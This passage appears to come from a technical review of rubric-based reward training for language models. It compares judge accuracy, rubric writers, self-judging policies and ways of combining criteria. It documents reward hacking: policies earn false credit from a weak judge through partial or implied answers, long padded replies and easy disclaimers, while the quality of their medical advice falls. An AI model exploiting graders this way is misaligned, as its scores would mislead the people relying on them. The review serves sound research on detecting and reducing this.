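| JudgeBench | 73.1% → 75.7% (+2.6) | 61.7% → 63.6% (+1.9) |

Xie and colleagues suggest that rubrics help weaker judges more, but in this table that is true on only two of the four benchmarks. On RewardBench, Qwen3-8B gained less than the Llama judge, but it had little room to improve because it was already right 93% of the time. On RewardBench 2, it gained about four times as much as the Llama judge.

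Chance in making the rubric probably doesn't fully explain these differences. When the team repeated the whole procedure five times with different seeds, Qwen3-8B's accuracy had a standard deviation of less than half a point, though they did not repeat it for Llama. Even with a rubric, the Llama judge was less accurate on every benchmark than the Qwen judge without one. Replacing an 8B judge with one from another family could therefore reduce accuracy by far more than a rubric increases it.

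Within the Qwen family, rubrics raised the average score across the four benchmarks by 2.8 points for the 8B judge, 1.6 for 14B, 3.8 for 32B and 2.3 for 235B, with no clear trend by size. Some individual scores fell, although the paper states that rubrics improve judges consistently at all sizes. On RM-Bench, the 14B judge fell from 87.7% to 83.2% with the rubric based on human preferences but rose to 88.7% with the version based on GPT-4's scores. On JudgeBench, the GPT-4-based version lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 68.3% to 65.7%. A rubric that suits one judge may lower another's accuracy, so each pairing is worth testing before training.

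These results concern judging and do not show how much a policy would gain from the more accurate judge. Xie and colleagues trained one policy, again a 7B Qwen model, on preferences labelled with their rubric, and its style-corrected win rate on ArenaHard rose from 42.8% to 57.0%.

### Who writes the rubric

Gunjal and colleagues had several models write rubrics for HealthBench questions and trained a 7B policy on each set. In all but one case, the writer saw only the question. The policies then answered 1,000 questions that the team had set aside:

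| Rubric writer | Saw a reference answer? | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Yes | 35.9% |
| GPT-4o | No | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 32.7% |
| Qwen 72B | No | 32.7% |
| o3-mini | No | 32.4% |
| Qwen 7B | No | 31.9% |
| Qwen 32B | No | 31.1% |

Size made little difference within the Qwen family. The 72B writer's rubrics led to a score only 0.8 points higher than the 7B writer's, and the 32B writer came last. Giving o3-mini a reference answer raised the score from its rubrics by 3.5 points, more than the gap between the best and worst writers without one. A small writer with a good reference answer might therefore do better than a large writer without one, but Gunjal and colleagues gave reference answers only to strong writers.

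Elsewhere in the paper, a policy trained on HealthBench with rubrics that o3-mini wrote from reference answers scored 37.2%, although its description closely matches that of the run that scored 35.9%. If near-repeats can differ by 1.3 points, most of the ranking among rubric writers could be chance.

Physicians did not write better rubrics than a model given a reference answer. Policies trained on the physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%, compared with 35.9% for those trained on the model's rubrics. The contents of the rubric had some effect, since keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%. Removing the criteria that describe mistakes made no difference, and removing the labels that mark criteria as essential or optional raised the score to 38.8%. The researchers suggest that models are poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make, so the criteria meant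 to penalize mistakes may miss the ones that occur.

A more accurate judge does not necessarily write more useful rubrics. Xie and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 each write rubrics, then swapped them among the judges. Claude was the most accurate judge, but its rubrics helped the other models less than Qwen's did. GPT-4o gained 7 points on RewardBench 2 from Qwen3-32B's rubric. The test measured accuracy on fixed answers, so it doesn't show which model's rubrics are best for training a policy.

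### When the policy is its own judge

A policy can also judge its own answers, provided that it sees the rubric only when judging. This removes the need for a separate judge, but it means that the policy and judge change size together, so a 32B policy has a 32B judge. The judge may also overlook the same mistakes that the policy makes.

In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) tried this with Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B. They trained on 4,000 of the easier HealthBench conversations and tested on the 1,000 hardest. In one run, an unchanged copy of Qwen3-32B judged the 32B policy's answers. In others, the policy judged its own answers, so the judge changed with every update.

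A model can score its own answers far too high. Before training, Qwen3-32B gave its answers to the hard questions an average of 0.288, while GPT-4.1, which agrees better with physicians, gave them 0.147. Ye and colleagues therefore used GPT-4.1 to score the trained policies. At 32B, the policies that judged themselves still scored higher than the policy trained under the unchanged copy. They reached 0.486 and 0.500, depending on how much randomness the judging involved, compared with 0.446.

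Ye and colleagues also checked whether training made the policy a worse judge. HealthBench includes physicians' verdicts on whether answers meet particular criteria, and macro F1 measures how well a judge reproduces them. Qwen3-32B started at 0.670, compared with 0.709 for GPT-4.1. After training with the unchanged copy as its judge, it scored 0.675. In the self-judging run, the policy's agreement with physicians rose as its answers became longer. This may be why letting the judge change did no harm, although the study has too few runs to show that a changing judge is better than a fixed one.

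Under GRPO, self-praise that applies equally to all the answers in a group cancels out, but a preference for longer answers does not. In these experiments, answers grew to the limit of about 6,000 tokens. The policies improved most in completeness and use of context, but their communication became less concise and readable. GPT-4.1 assigned the final scores using HealthBench's own rubrics, so those scores could correct for a lenient judge but not for what the rubrics leave out.

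The evidence for the 8B policy is weaker because Qwen3-32B, not GPT-4.1, graded its results, so it is unclear how much of its gain a stronger judge would confirm. Ye and colleagues also tried to teach the policies to judge better by adding 1,000 GPT-4.1 verdicts to the training data. With them, the 8B policy's score rose from 0.354 to 0.380, but the 32B policy did worse. The 8B run then collapsed into repetitive text after about 600 steps, while the 32B run remained stable. The larger model may be more robust, but it is unclear from this comparison whether its advantage came from being a better policy or a better judge.

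*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), a second study of self-judging, also consulted people. It trained models to write research plans and used a frozen copy of the starting policy as the judge. The main policy was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Much larger models prepared the rubrics. Llama 4 Maverick extracted a research goal and 15 criteria for a good plan from each published paper, and Claude Sonnet 4 reduced the criteria to ten.

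The rubric draws on a paper in which researchers have already solved the problem, so it gives the judge information that the policy lacks. Checking a plan against the rubric should be easier than writing the plan, even for a copy of the same model. For each criterion, the judge also had to list any violations of seven general guidelines, such as being specific and leaving no obvious flaws. The plan met the criterion only if the list was empty. Goel and colleagues also limited plan length after early runs had produced much longer plans.

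Machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans and preferred the trained policy's plan to the original model's for 70% of the research goals. They also approved 84% of the criteria. For medical papers and recent preprints from several sciences, a jury of frontier models scored the plans against the rubrics, and the relative improvements were 12% to 22%. The expert comparison is stronger evidence because experts comparing whole plans can notice problems that the criteria don't cover.

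*PaperGym* (2026), a later method for training models to plan research, objects to rubrics of this kind because a policy can earn reward by paraphrasing the goal when the goal and the criteria come from the same text. An example published by Goel and colleagues shows the risk. About half of its ten criteria repeat requirements stated in the goal. For instance, the goal asks for a fully automated framework that works for a large number of tools, and two criteria check for those properties. The experts' preferences make it unlikely that paraphrasing explains the whole improvement in machine learning. The medical results have no such support, because the jury used the same kind of rubric as the training judge.

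Goel and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their method uses a copy of each starting policy as its judge, so changing the policy's size or family also changes the judge's. If a larger model improves more, it could be because it learns better or because it receives better rewards. Separating these causes requires using the same judge for policies of different sizes.

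## One rubric, three policy sizes and a weak judge

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on the same medical questions and rubrics, under the same judge. This is the most direct published test of how policy size matters under a rubric reward. It extended a larger project on a 7B policy, in which the team varied the judge and the subject, and the 14B and 32B results can be understood only by comparison with the 7B ones.

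### The set-up

All the policies are Qwen2.5-Instruct models. The questions and rubrics come from *RubricHub* (2026), a collection of about 110,000 questions with automatically generated rubrics. Its medical questions average more than 30 criteria each.

The team trained the 7B policy four times, once for each combination of question set (medical or science) and judge (GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B). They trained the 14B and 32B policies once each, on the medical questions with GPT-4o-mini. Every run used GRPO with 16 sampled answers per question and the same learning rate, KL penalty and other settings. The judge received each answer with the whole rubric and returned an explanation and a verdict for each criterion. The panel of three frontier models that supplied the reference reward got the same instructions and scored answers to 300 evaluation questions at regular checkpoints.

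### A weak judge and a strong one

To choose the two judges, the team compared several candidates with the majority vote of the panel. The test answers came from the untrained 7B policy, which had answered 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. A false positive is a criterion that the candidate credits and the panel rejects, and a false negative is the reverse. Four of the candidates did as follows:

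| Judge | Agreement, medical | Agreement, science | False positives, medical | False positives, science | False negatives, medical | False negatives, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

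These percentages are shares of all verdicts, so they understate how much of the reward is false. If an answer meets 30 of every 100 medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini correctly credits 23.2 of them, misses 6.8, and wrongly credits 10.3 that the answer doesn't meet. That makes 33.5 credits, 31% of them wrong. The same calculation gives 15% for GPT-OSS-120B. In science, GPT-4o-mini's share would be 44%.

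"Weak" and "strong" here refer to a judge's accuracy, which its size doesn't reliably predict. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), GPT-OSS-120B has 116.8 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion per token, while GPT-OSS-20B has 20.9 billion and uses 3.6 billion. The smaller model agreed with the panel almost as often as the larger one. Qwen3-30B-A3B has more parameters than GPT-OSS-20B but wrongly credited about a third of all criteria. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o-mini, so the contrast between the two training judges is not evidence about the effect of judge size.

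Mahmoud and colleagues also checked the judges against human experts, using about 3,200 expert verdicts in each subject on answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. On macro F1, scaled to 100, the strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored about 80 in both subjects, which was as good as the panel members' 79 to 81. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The panel is still the better reference, because the policy never trains on its verdicts and the panel combines models from three developers, though one of them is OpenAI, which also made both training judges. No judge could be expected to match human labels perfectly, because experts disagree with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) puts the agreement between physicians on that benchmark at a macro F1 of 57 to 73, depending on the theme.

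### The exploitation rate

A proxy reward that rises faster than the reference reward shows that something is wrong, but not how much of the newly earned reward is false. Mahmoud and colleagues measure this with the exploitation rate. It considers only newly credited criteria, which the training judge accepts at the end of a stretch of training but did not accept at its start:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

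In this invented example, a policy answers the same medical question at two checkpoints:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, first checkpoint | Training judge, second checkpoint | Panel, second checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the condition | 3 | met | met | all accept |
| Gives the right dose | 4 | not met | met | all accept |
| Lists three warning signs | 3 | not met | met | all reject |
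| Says when to see a doctor | 2 | not met | met | one accepts, two reject |
| Explains the cause | 1 | not met | not met | all reject |

The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. The panel unanimously rejects one of them, with a weight of 3, so the exploitation rate is 3/9, or 33%. The first criterion does not count because the judge had already credited it.

The disputed criterion adds only to the denominator of the exploitation rate, which makes the rate a cautious estimate, since two of the three panel members think that credit was also false. The reference reward is strict in the opposite direction, because it credits a criterion only if all three accept it. In the example, the proxy reward rises from 3/13 to 12/13, while the reference reward at the second checkpoint is 7/13. The 5/13 gap includes the disputed criterion, so it may overstate the judge's errors.

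### What happened at 7B

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the 7B policy's exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end of training, most of the policy's newly earned reward came from criteria that all three panel members marked as unmet. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the exploitation rate was lower and showed no upward trend.

The exploitation rate can rise because real progress slows, even if the policy gets no better at fooling the judge. Suppose that early in training the policy newly meets criteria with a total weight of 3, and the judge wrongly credits another 2. The exploitation rate is 40%. If real progress later slows to 1 while the false credit stays at 2, the rate climbs to 67%. A similar slowdown probably explains part of the rise in medicine, where the reference reward went up by 0.053 in the first 50 steps but by only 0.021 between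 steps 150 and 250.

But the policy also got worse in absolute terms. Besides the panel's scores, the team measured performance on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader:

| Training step | Reference reward, weak judge | HealthBench, weak judge | HealthBench, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
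| 250 | 0.379 | 0.291 | 0.307 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then declined. With the strong judge, it kept rising until step 350 and stayed close to that level. The decline under the weak judge erased about a fifth of the improvement up to the peak (the paper's text gives 25%, but its own scores give 19%). The policy still finished well above its starting point on both measures, and stopping at step 200 would have kept nearly all of the gain.

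To find out how the judge went wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.4 explain each false credit in one sentence, then had a smaller model sort the explanations. Three kinds of mistake recurred. The judge gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, such as listing two items when the criterion required three. It also credited claims that the answer implied but never stated, and it accepted a related idea in place of the one the criterion specified. The judge's instructions already required it to reject a criterion if any part was missing, so clearer instructions probably would not have helped much with partial answers.

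### The same judge with 14B and 32B policies

The exploitation rate hardly depended on the size of the policy. It began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points during training at 7B, 14B and 32B. The proxy reward also ended at a similar level in all three runs, but the larger policies reached higher reference rewards.

The larger policies therefore ended with a smaller gap between proxy and reference reward, even though their exploitation rate rose just as far. The two measures can differ because the exploitation rate excludes criteria the judge credited at the start. A larger policy can begin by actually meeting more criteria and still get as much of its new reward from criteria it doesn't meet as a smaller policy does.

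The reference reward also peaked at different times:

| Policy | Last checkpoint | Peak of the reference reward |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | step 475 | step 250 |
| 14B | step 450 | step 200 |
| 32B | step 400 | step 400 |

The 32B policy's best checkpoint was its last. Its exploitation rate had risen as much as the others', but the panel did not yet judge its answers to be getting worse. Overoptimization therefore appears in this experiment only at 7B and 14B. With more training, the 32B policy might have declined or levelled off.

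This order differs from the one in the story-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues, where the largest policy peaked first under a thinking judge. Neither order is certain, because peaks are hard to locate when the curve is flat. In one set of the team's measurements, the 7B policy's reference reward differed by only 0.0003 between steps 250 and 350, so the peak could easily have come a hundred steps later in another run.

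Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that exploitation of a weak judge is not limited to small models, and the evidence supports this. A rise of 25 points in three runs is unlikely to be due to chance, although each size had only one seed and the published error bands cover only variation from the choice of evaluation questions.

The evidence does not establish that exploitation is independent of policy size. With one run per size, a moderate difference between 7B and 32B could go unnoticed. The runs also had different lengths, and all three policies used the same learning rate, which may suit one size better than another. The team did not report how far each policy had moved from its starting point, so the 32B policy may have reached the same exploitation rate after a larger or smaller change in its answers. The three sizes span less than a factor of five and come from one family.

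The biggest gap is that no run used the strong judge to train a 14B or 32B policy. The judge's 92% agreement with the panel was measured on answers from the untrained 7B model. Answers from a 32B policy may contain subtler mistakes, so a judge that is reliable at 7B could be a weak judge at 32B. These runs therefore don't establish whether the exploitation rate would stay flat for a 32B policy trained under a good judge.

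### Smaller policies and what training does to the judge

*Rubric Dropout*, published in August 2026, extends the range to smaller models. It also uses RubricHub rubrics and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but its policies are Qwen3 models at 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 provides the reference scores. The study also comes from Scale AI and shares an author with the earlier paper, so it is not fully independent. It mainly tests a change to the reward, but it includes an ordinary run at each size for comparison.

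In the table below, late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600. "False credit" is the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Sonnet 4.6 rejected over the same steps. HealthBench-Hard is the hardest part of HealthBench, and ResearchQA consists of questions about scientific research.

| Policy | HealthBench-Hard: peak → late | False credit | ResearchQA: peak → late | False credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
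| 1.7B | 19.8 → 16.3 | 57.6% | 50.3 → 34.4 | 48.3% |
| 4B | 27.9 → 23.2 | 47.1% | 63.2 → 41.6 | 46.7% |
| 8B | 31.2 → 28.2 | 40.4% | 67.5 → 50.4 | 37.3% |

In both subjects, policies of all three sizes peaked and then got worse. The larger policies had higher reference scores and less false credit, but the judge gave all three between 93% and 98% of the available reward on the training questions. Mahmoud and colleagues also found, in policies from 7B to 32B, that a weak judge scored all sizes about equally although the larger ones were better and received less false credit. In both studies, policies of every size received some false credit.

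The size of the later decline shows no clear trend with policy size. On HealthBench-Hard, the 4B policy lost the most points and the 8B policy the fewest. *Rubric Dropout* reports two runs of one version of its method on the 4B policy with medical questions, and their late scores were 26.2 and 23.1. This 3.1-point difference is about as large as the declines on HealthBench-Hard, so the differences between those declines may be due to chance.

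The study also shows why a judge's accuracy on an untrained policy's answers can be misleading. Mahmoud and colleagues measured false positives of 10.3% for GPT-4o-mini on medical answers by an untrained policy. On HealthBench-Hard answers by the 8B policy after 600 training steps, GPT-4o-mini accepted 87.7% of the criteria and Sonnet 4.6 accepted 48.7%. If Sonnet 4.6 is taken as correct, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted 41.5% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 2.5%. The two studies used different questions and reference judges, so their error rates are not strictly comparable. Still, a fourfold difference suggests that training steers the policy toward answers the judge gets wrong. Anyone choosing a judge should therefore test it on answers from a partly trained policy of the intended size.

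### A stopping signal without a judge

If a run under a weak judge peaks and then declines, it is hard to know when to stop training. The training reward doesn't help because it keeps rising, and a panel of frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure called the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy itself.

To calculate it, they put the rubric into the policy's instructions and let the policy write answers that follow the criteria. They then measure how probable the policy finds those answers in two situations, with the rubric in its instructions and without it. The gap can be written as

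gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

with both averages taken per token. The gap is normally negative, because answers written to satisfy a rubric are more likely when the policy can see it. If training teaches the policy to produce such answers unprompted, the gap moves toward zero. For example, the averages might be −1.0 without the rubric and −0.6 with it before training, a gap of −0.4. If the first average later rises to −0.8 and the second stays the same, the gap shrinks to −0.2. When the gap stops shrinking or widens again, the policy is no longer learning what the rubric asks for, and training should stop.

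At 7B and 14B, the gap was closest to zero at the checkpoint where the reference reward peaked (steps 250 and 200). At 32B, the gap was closest to zero at step 325, but the reference reward peaked at step 400. On a 100-point scale, stopping when the gap was closest to zero would have given a reference reward at most 0.13 points below the peak at any size. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward would have given one 0.45 to 1.81 points below the peak.

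The correlation between the gap and the reference reward was at least 0.96 in all three runs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two curves that rise quickly and then flatten will correlate strongly. The match between the peaks is better evidence, but only two of the three runs contain a decline that the signal could have detected. The 32B run shows only that the signal would have stopped training early with little loss.

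The method would fail if the policy's answers with the rubric in view got worse during training, because the gap could then close without any improvement. The team ruled this out for the two 7B runs with the weak judge. In medicine, the reference reward for these answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83. The untrained policy scored 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it, while the trained policy never scored above 0.38 without it. Many criteria state the fact an answer should contain, so copying them earns a lot of reward. Much of the effect of rubric training at 7B may therefore come from teaching the policy which points to mention.

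The researchers also considered answer length, which does not explain the closing gap on its own. The gap kept closing under the strong judge, where medical answers grew to 2.8 times their original length, but reversed under the weak judge, where they grew to 4.1 times. If length alone closed the gap, it would have closed more under the weak judge.

### Judges who do not see the rubric

Even a judge that applies the rubric well can reward worse answers if the rubric leaves out something important. To check for this, Mahmoud and colleagues took the 7B medical policy trained under the strong judge and compared its final answers to 500 questions with those of the untrained model.

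When the panel members used the rubric, they preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of the questions. When the same three models compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. They also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
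| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Overall quality fell less under the strong judge. In medicine it fell by 0.95 points, compared with 2.26 under the weak judge in the same set of measurements. In science it fell by 0.31 and 1.65 points, respectively. But judges without a rubric did not prefer the trained policy overall in any of the four runs. The policy's highest win rate was 37.6%, in science under the strong judge.

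A likely cause is that the rubrics mainly reward answers for what they include. The team had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria for these 500 questions. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a list of symptoms, made up 90.2% of the total weight, while those that penalize faults, such as false statements or invented details, made up only 8.6%. During training, the share of content criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share for criteria about faults fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on criteria for safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to any answer.

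The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. As the policy met more content criteria on a question, its answers tended to become longer and contain more claims, including more false ones. The proportion of claims that were false was practically unrelated to the number of content criteria met (a correlation of −0.01), so answers that met more criteria contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims. These correlations come from one training run, and the researchers do not claim to have shown that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline. Testing that would require training on rubrics that give more weight to faults.

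Even in the comparison without a rubric, the judges' instructions named the first five qualities in the table and ranked a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors. This put the longer answers at a disadvantage, and people asking medical questions might weigh completeness differently. The lower ratings for factual correctness, which all three judges gave, are harder to dismiss.

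The size of the effect also depends on the questions. On HealthBench, the same policy's answers became only 1.7 times as long, and overall quality fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. Judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 57% of the HealthBench questions that had a clear winner under both methods. HealthBench rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to faults, but the policy never trained on them, so those penalties cannot have restrained its answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a later study of additive aggregation, found a similar loss of quality in clinical consultations. But its two judges disagreed about whether training had helped in science, and both preferred the trained policy in dialogue and writing. The reversal is best established for medical advice, where an extra false claim in a long answer can do harm.

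The self-internalization gap does not detect this failure. It measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, and under the strong judge it kept improving nearly to the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. A higher reference reward at 14B or 32B does not show that larger policies avoid the problem either, because the panel computes that reward from the same rubric. A larger policy may know more and make fewer mistakes in a long answer, or it may just cover more of the rubric at greater length. Mahmoud and colleagues ran the rubric-free comparison only for their 7B policies.

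## How criteria are combined, and which ones a policy can learn from

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that their trained policy's answers got worse because the rubrics included too little about faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published in September 2026, attributes the problem mainly to rewards that add up separate verdicts, which let a policy make up for a missed decision with easy extras. The study tested two policy sizes, so it also shows whether a larger policy avoids the problem.

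### Higher coverage, worse advice

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on RubricHub's medical questions, using GRPO with eight answers per question and no KL penalty. Doubao-mini, a ByteDance model, was the judge. They used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to score each policy in two ways on HealthBench. Rubric coverage uses the criteria written for each conversation, which are similar in kind to the training rubrics. Appropriateness uses a separate set of physicians' criteria, which the researchers kept out of training. These criteria are for judging whether the answer makes the right decision for the person, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

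| Policy | Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | None (untrained) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| 4B | Additive | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| 4B | Grouped (ProRubric) | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| 8B | None (untrained) | 31.4 | 62.5 |
| 8B | Additive | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| 8B | Grouped (ProRubric) | 39.9 | 45.8 |

Additive training raised coverage by about 5 points at both sizes, but appropriateness fell by 33.0 points for the 8B policy (53% of its starting score) and 28.1 points for the 4B policy (52%). After training, the 8B policy gave less appropriate answers than the untrained 4B model. Each trained score is an average of three runs with different seeds, and the runs differed by far less than the drop.

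Most of the drop in appropriateness came early. When the team retrained the 4B policy and tested it every 50 steps, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 by the first test and to 23.8 after 300 steps. An additively trained policy answered the test message "My baby has a fever" in 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which is that the emergency referral should not be buried in a long answer.

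### How easy criteria make up for a missed decision

Under additive aggregation with positive weights, the expected reward is the weighted average of the policy's chances of meeting each criterion. Raising one of these chances by 0.1 increases the expected reward by 0.1 times that criterion's share of the total weight, regardless of which other criteria the answer meets. If a correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water have equal weights, the policy gains equally from learning either, but the reminder is much easier to learn. The researchers call this compensation, because reward from easy criteria makes up for missing a critical one.

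They checked for this incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and measuring how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, so an answer could lose its most important recommendation and still score higher by naming one item. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test added 0.3 points. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning also moved the reward by about a point, so the effects of deleting the advice and adding the test are too small to distinguish from noise.

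### Grouping the criteria

The study's remedy, ProRubric, makes some criteria count only together. Before training, a language model sorts each question's criteria into two to five groups, which roughly follow the stages of the clinical task. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, it sorted 32 criteria into emergency recognition (weight 59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). Each group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights.

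For each group,

s = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

Each c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion (or avoids the fault it describes) and 0 if not, so s is 1 only when everything in the group holds. The reward is then the weighted average of the groups:

reward = (W₁s₁ + W₂s₂ + … + W_K s_K) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_K)

In the earlier example about sodium bicarbonate, one answer gave only the correct dose and another gave everything except the dose, and both earned 0.5. With all three criteria in one group, both would earn 0, and only the complete answer would earn 1. Meeting the other criteria could then no longer compensate for a missing dose, but the correct dose alone would earn no credit.

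The derivative shows how the incentive changes. If the criteria are independent, the expected reward rises with a criterion's p at a rate of

(group's share of total weight) × (product of the p's of the group's other criteria)

A criterion is worth almost nothing if the policy usually fails the rest of the group, and nearly the whole group's weight if the policy almost always meets the rest.

The generator also rewrites each group as a short description, and the judge gives one verdict per description. Each description ends with a failure clause, a condition that fails the group whatever else the answer contains, such as delaying urgent care. The group scores are still added together, so a policy can make up for failing one group by passing another.

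That may be why ProRubric regained only 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost at 4B and 16.3 of the 33.0 lost at 8B. Its 4B answers still averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 11,700 under additive training and 3,000 for the untrained model.

### Testing other explanations

ProRubric changes both the wording of the criteria and the way they combine. To separate the two, the team grouped the original criteria without rewriting them. They also tried implicit aggregation, the single overall rating that Gunjal and colleagues had used, and several changes that left the sum in place. These are the results for the 4B policy:

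| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Additive, answer limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Additive, critical criteria weighted three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Additive, KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| Additive, KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Additive, plus one criterion about appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
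| Original criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Length alone does not explain the loss of appropriateness, because answers that were 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate. The strong KL penalty restored most of what was lost, but mainly by preventing learning. Coverage rose by only 1.8 points, and the answers stayed about as long as the untrained model's.

Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them recovered 8.9 points. The overall rating did at least as well, though it has no all-or-nothing groups. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit within each group scored 36.3, about as well as the strict version. None of these methods rewards each criterion separately.

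The result with one extra criterion complicates this explanation. That criterion, which tests whether the answer addresses the question, stays in scope and suits the person asking, recovered 8.2 points even though the reward was still a plain sum. The researchers leave it out of their method because it closely resembles what the physicians' criteria test. Still, the result supports Mahmoud and colleagues' view that the rubric's contents matter, and the two explanations are compatible.

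Appropriateness fell whichever judge did the evaluation, but the size of the loss depended on the judge. Under Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge, coverage rose 17.7 points and appropriateness fell 8.2. Under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, coverage rose 5.5 points and appropriateness fell 28.1. GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from a third family, ranked eleven models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts had a balanced F1 score of 0.62 against physicians' labels, close to the average physician's 0.65.

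Additive training lowered the 4B policy's appropriateness in three of the four subjects tested. On a separate set of general criteria, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, and rose by 16.0 in writing. The science rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, while the others averaged 27 to 32, so the differences could come from the subject, the rubric's form, or both.

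### Why one rubric teaches different policies different things

Under GRPO, a criterion that all the answers to a question meet, or all fail, cancels out and gives no signal of its own. With eight independent answers, the probability of identical verdicts is

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

This is about 66% when p is 0.05, under 1% when p is 0.5, and about 85% when p is 0.98. The policy therefore learns most from a criterion that it meets some of the time. A stronger policy has higher values of p, so it can learn different things from the same rubric.

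Two invented criteria show the effect:

| Criterion | Weak policy: p | Groups with no signal | Strong policy: p | Groups with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises seeing a doctor | 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.98 | 85% |
| Gives the correct dose | 0.05 | 66% | 0.5 | 0.8% |

With the same rubric, weights and judge, the weak policy learns mostly to advise seeing a doctor, while the strong one learns mostly to give the correct dose. Sampling more answers helps when successes are rare. Sampling 16 answers instead of eight lowers the chance that none succeeds from 66% to 44%, but it doubles the number of answers the policy must write and the judge must check.

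Many criteria in real training data provide no signal. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, examined three policies on four sets of rubrics. Depending on the policy and rubric set, 52% to 81% of criteria received the same verdict for every answer in a group.

Grouping criteria, so that an answer passes only if it meets all of them, can remove most of a weaker policy's training signal but almost none of a stronger one's. Suppose a group has three independent criteria. A policy that meets each with probability 0.3 passes the group with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, so eight answers get identical verdicts about 80% of the time. A policy that meets each with probability 0.8 passes the group with probability 0.512, and eight answers get identical verdicts less than 1% of the time. If the criteria were scored separately, at least one would distinguish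 between the answers more than 99% of the time for either policy.

The derivative shows the same effect. When three equally weighted criteria with a total weight of 1 are summed, expected reward rises at a rate of 1/3 with the probability of meeting any one of them. When they are grouped, the rate is 0.3² = 0.09 for the weaker policy and 0.8² = 0.64 for the stronger one. Grouping therefore weakens the incentive for the weaker policy and nearly doubles it for the stronger one.

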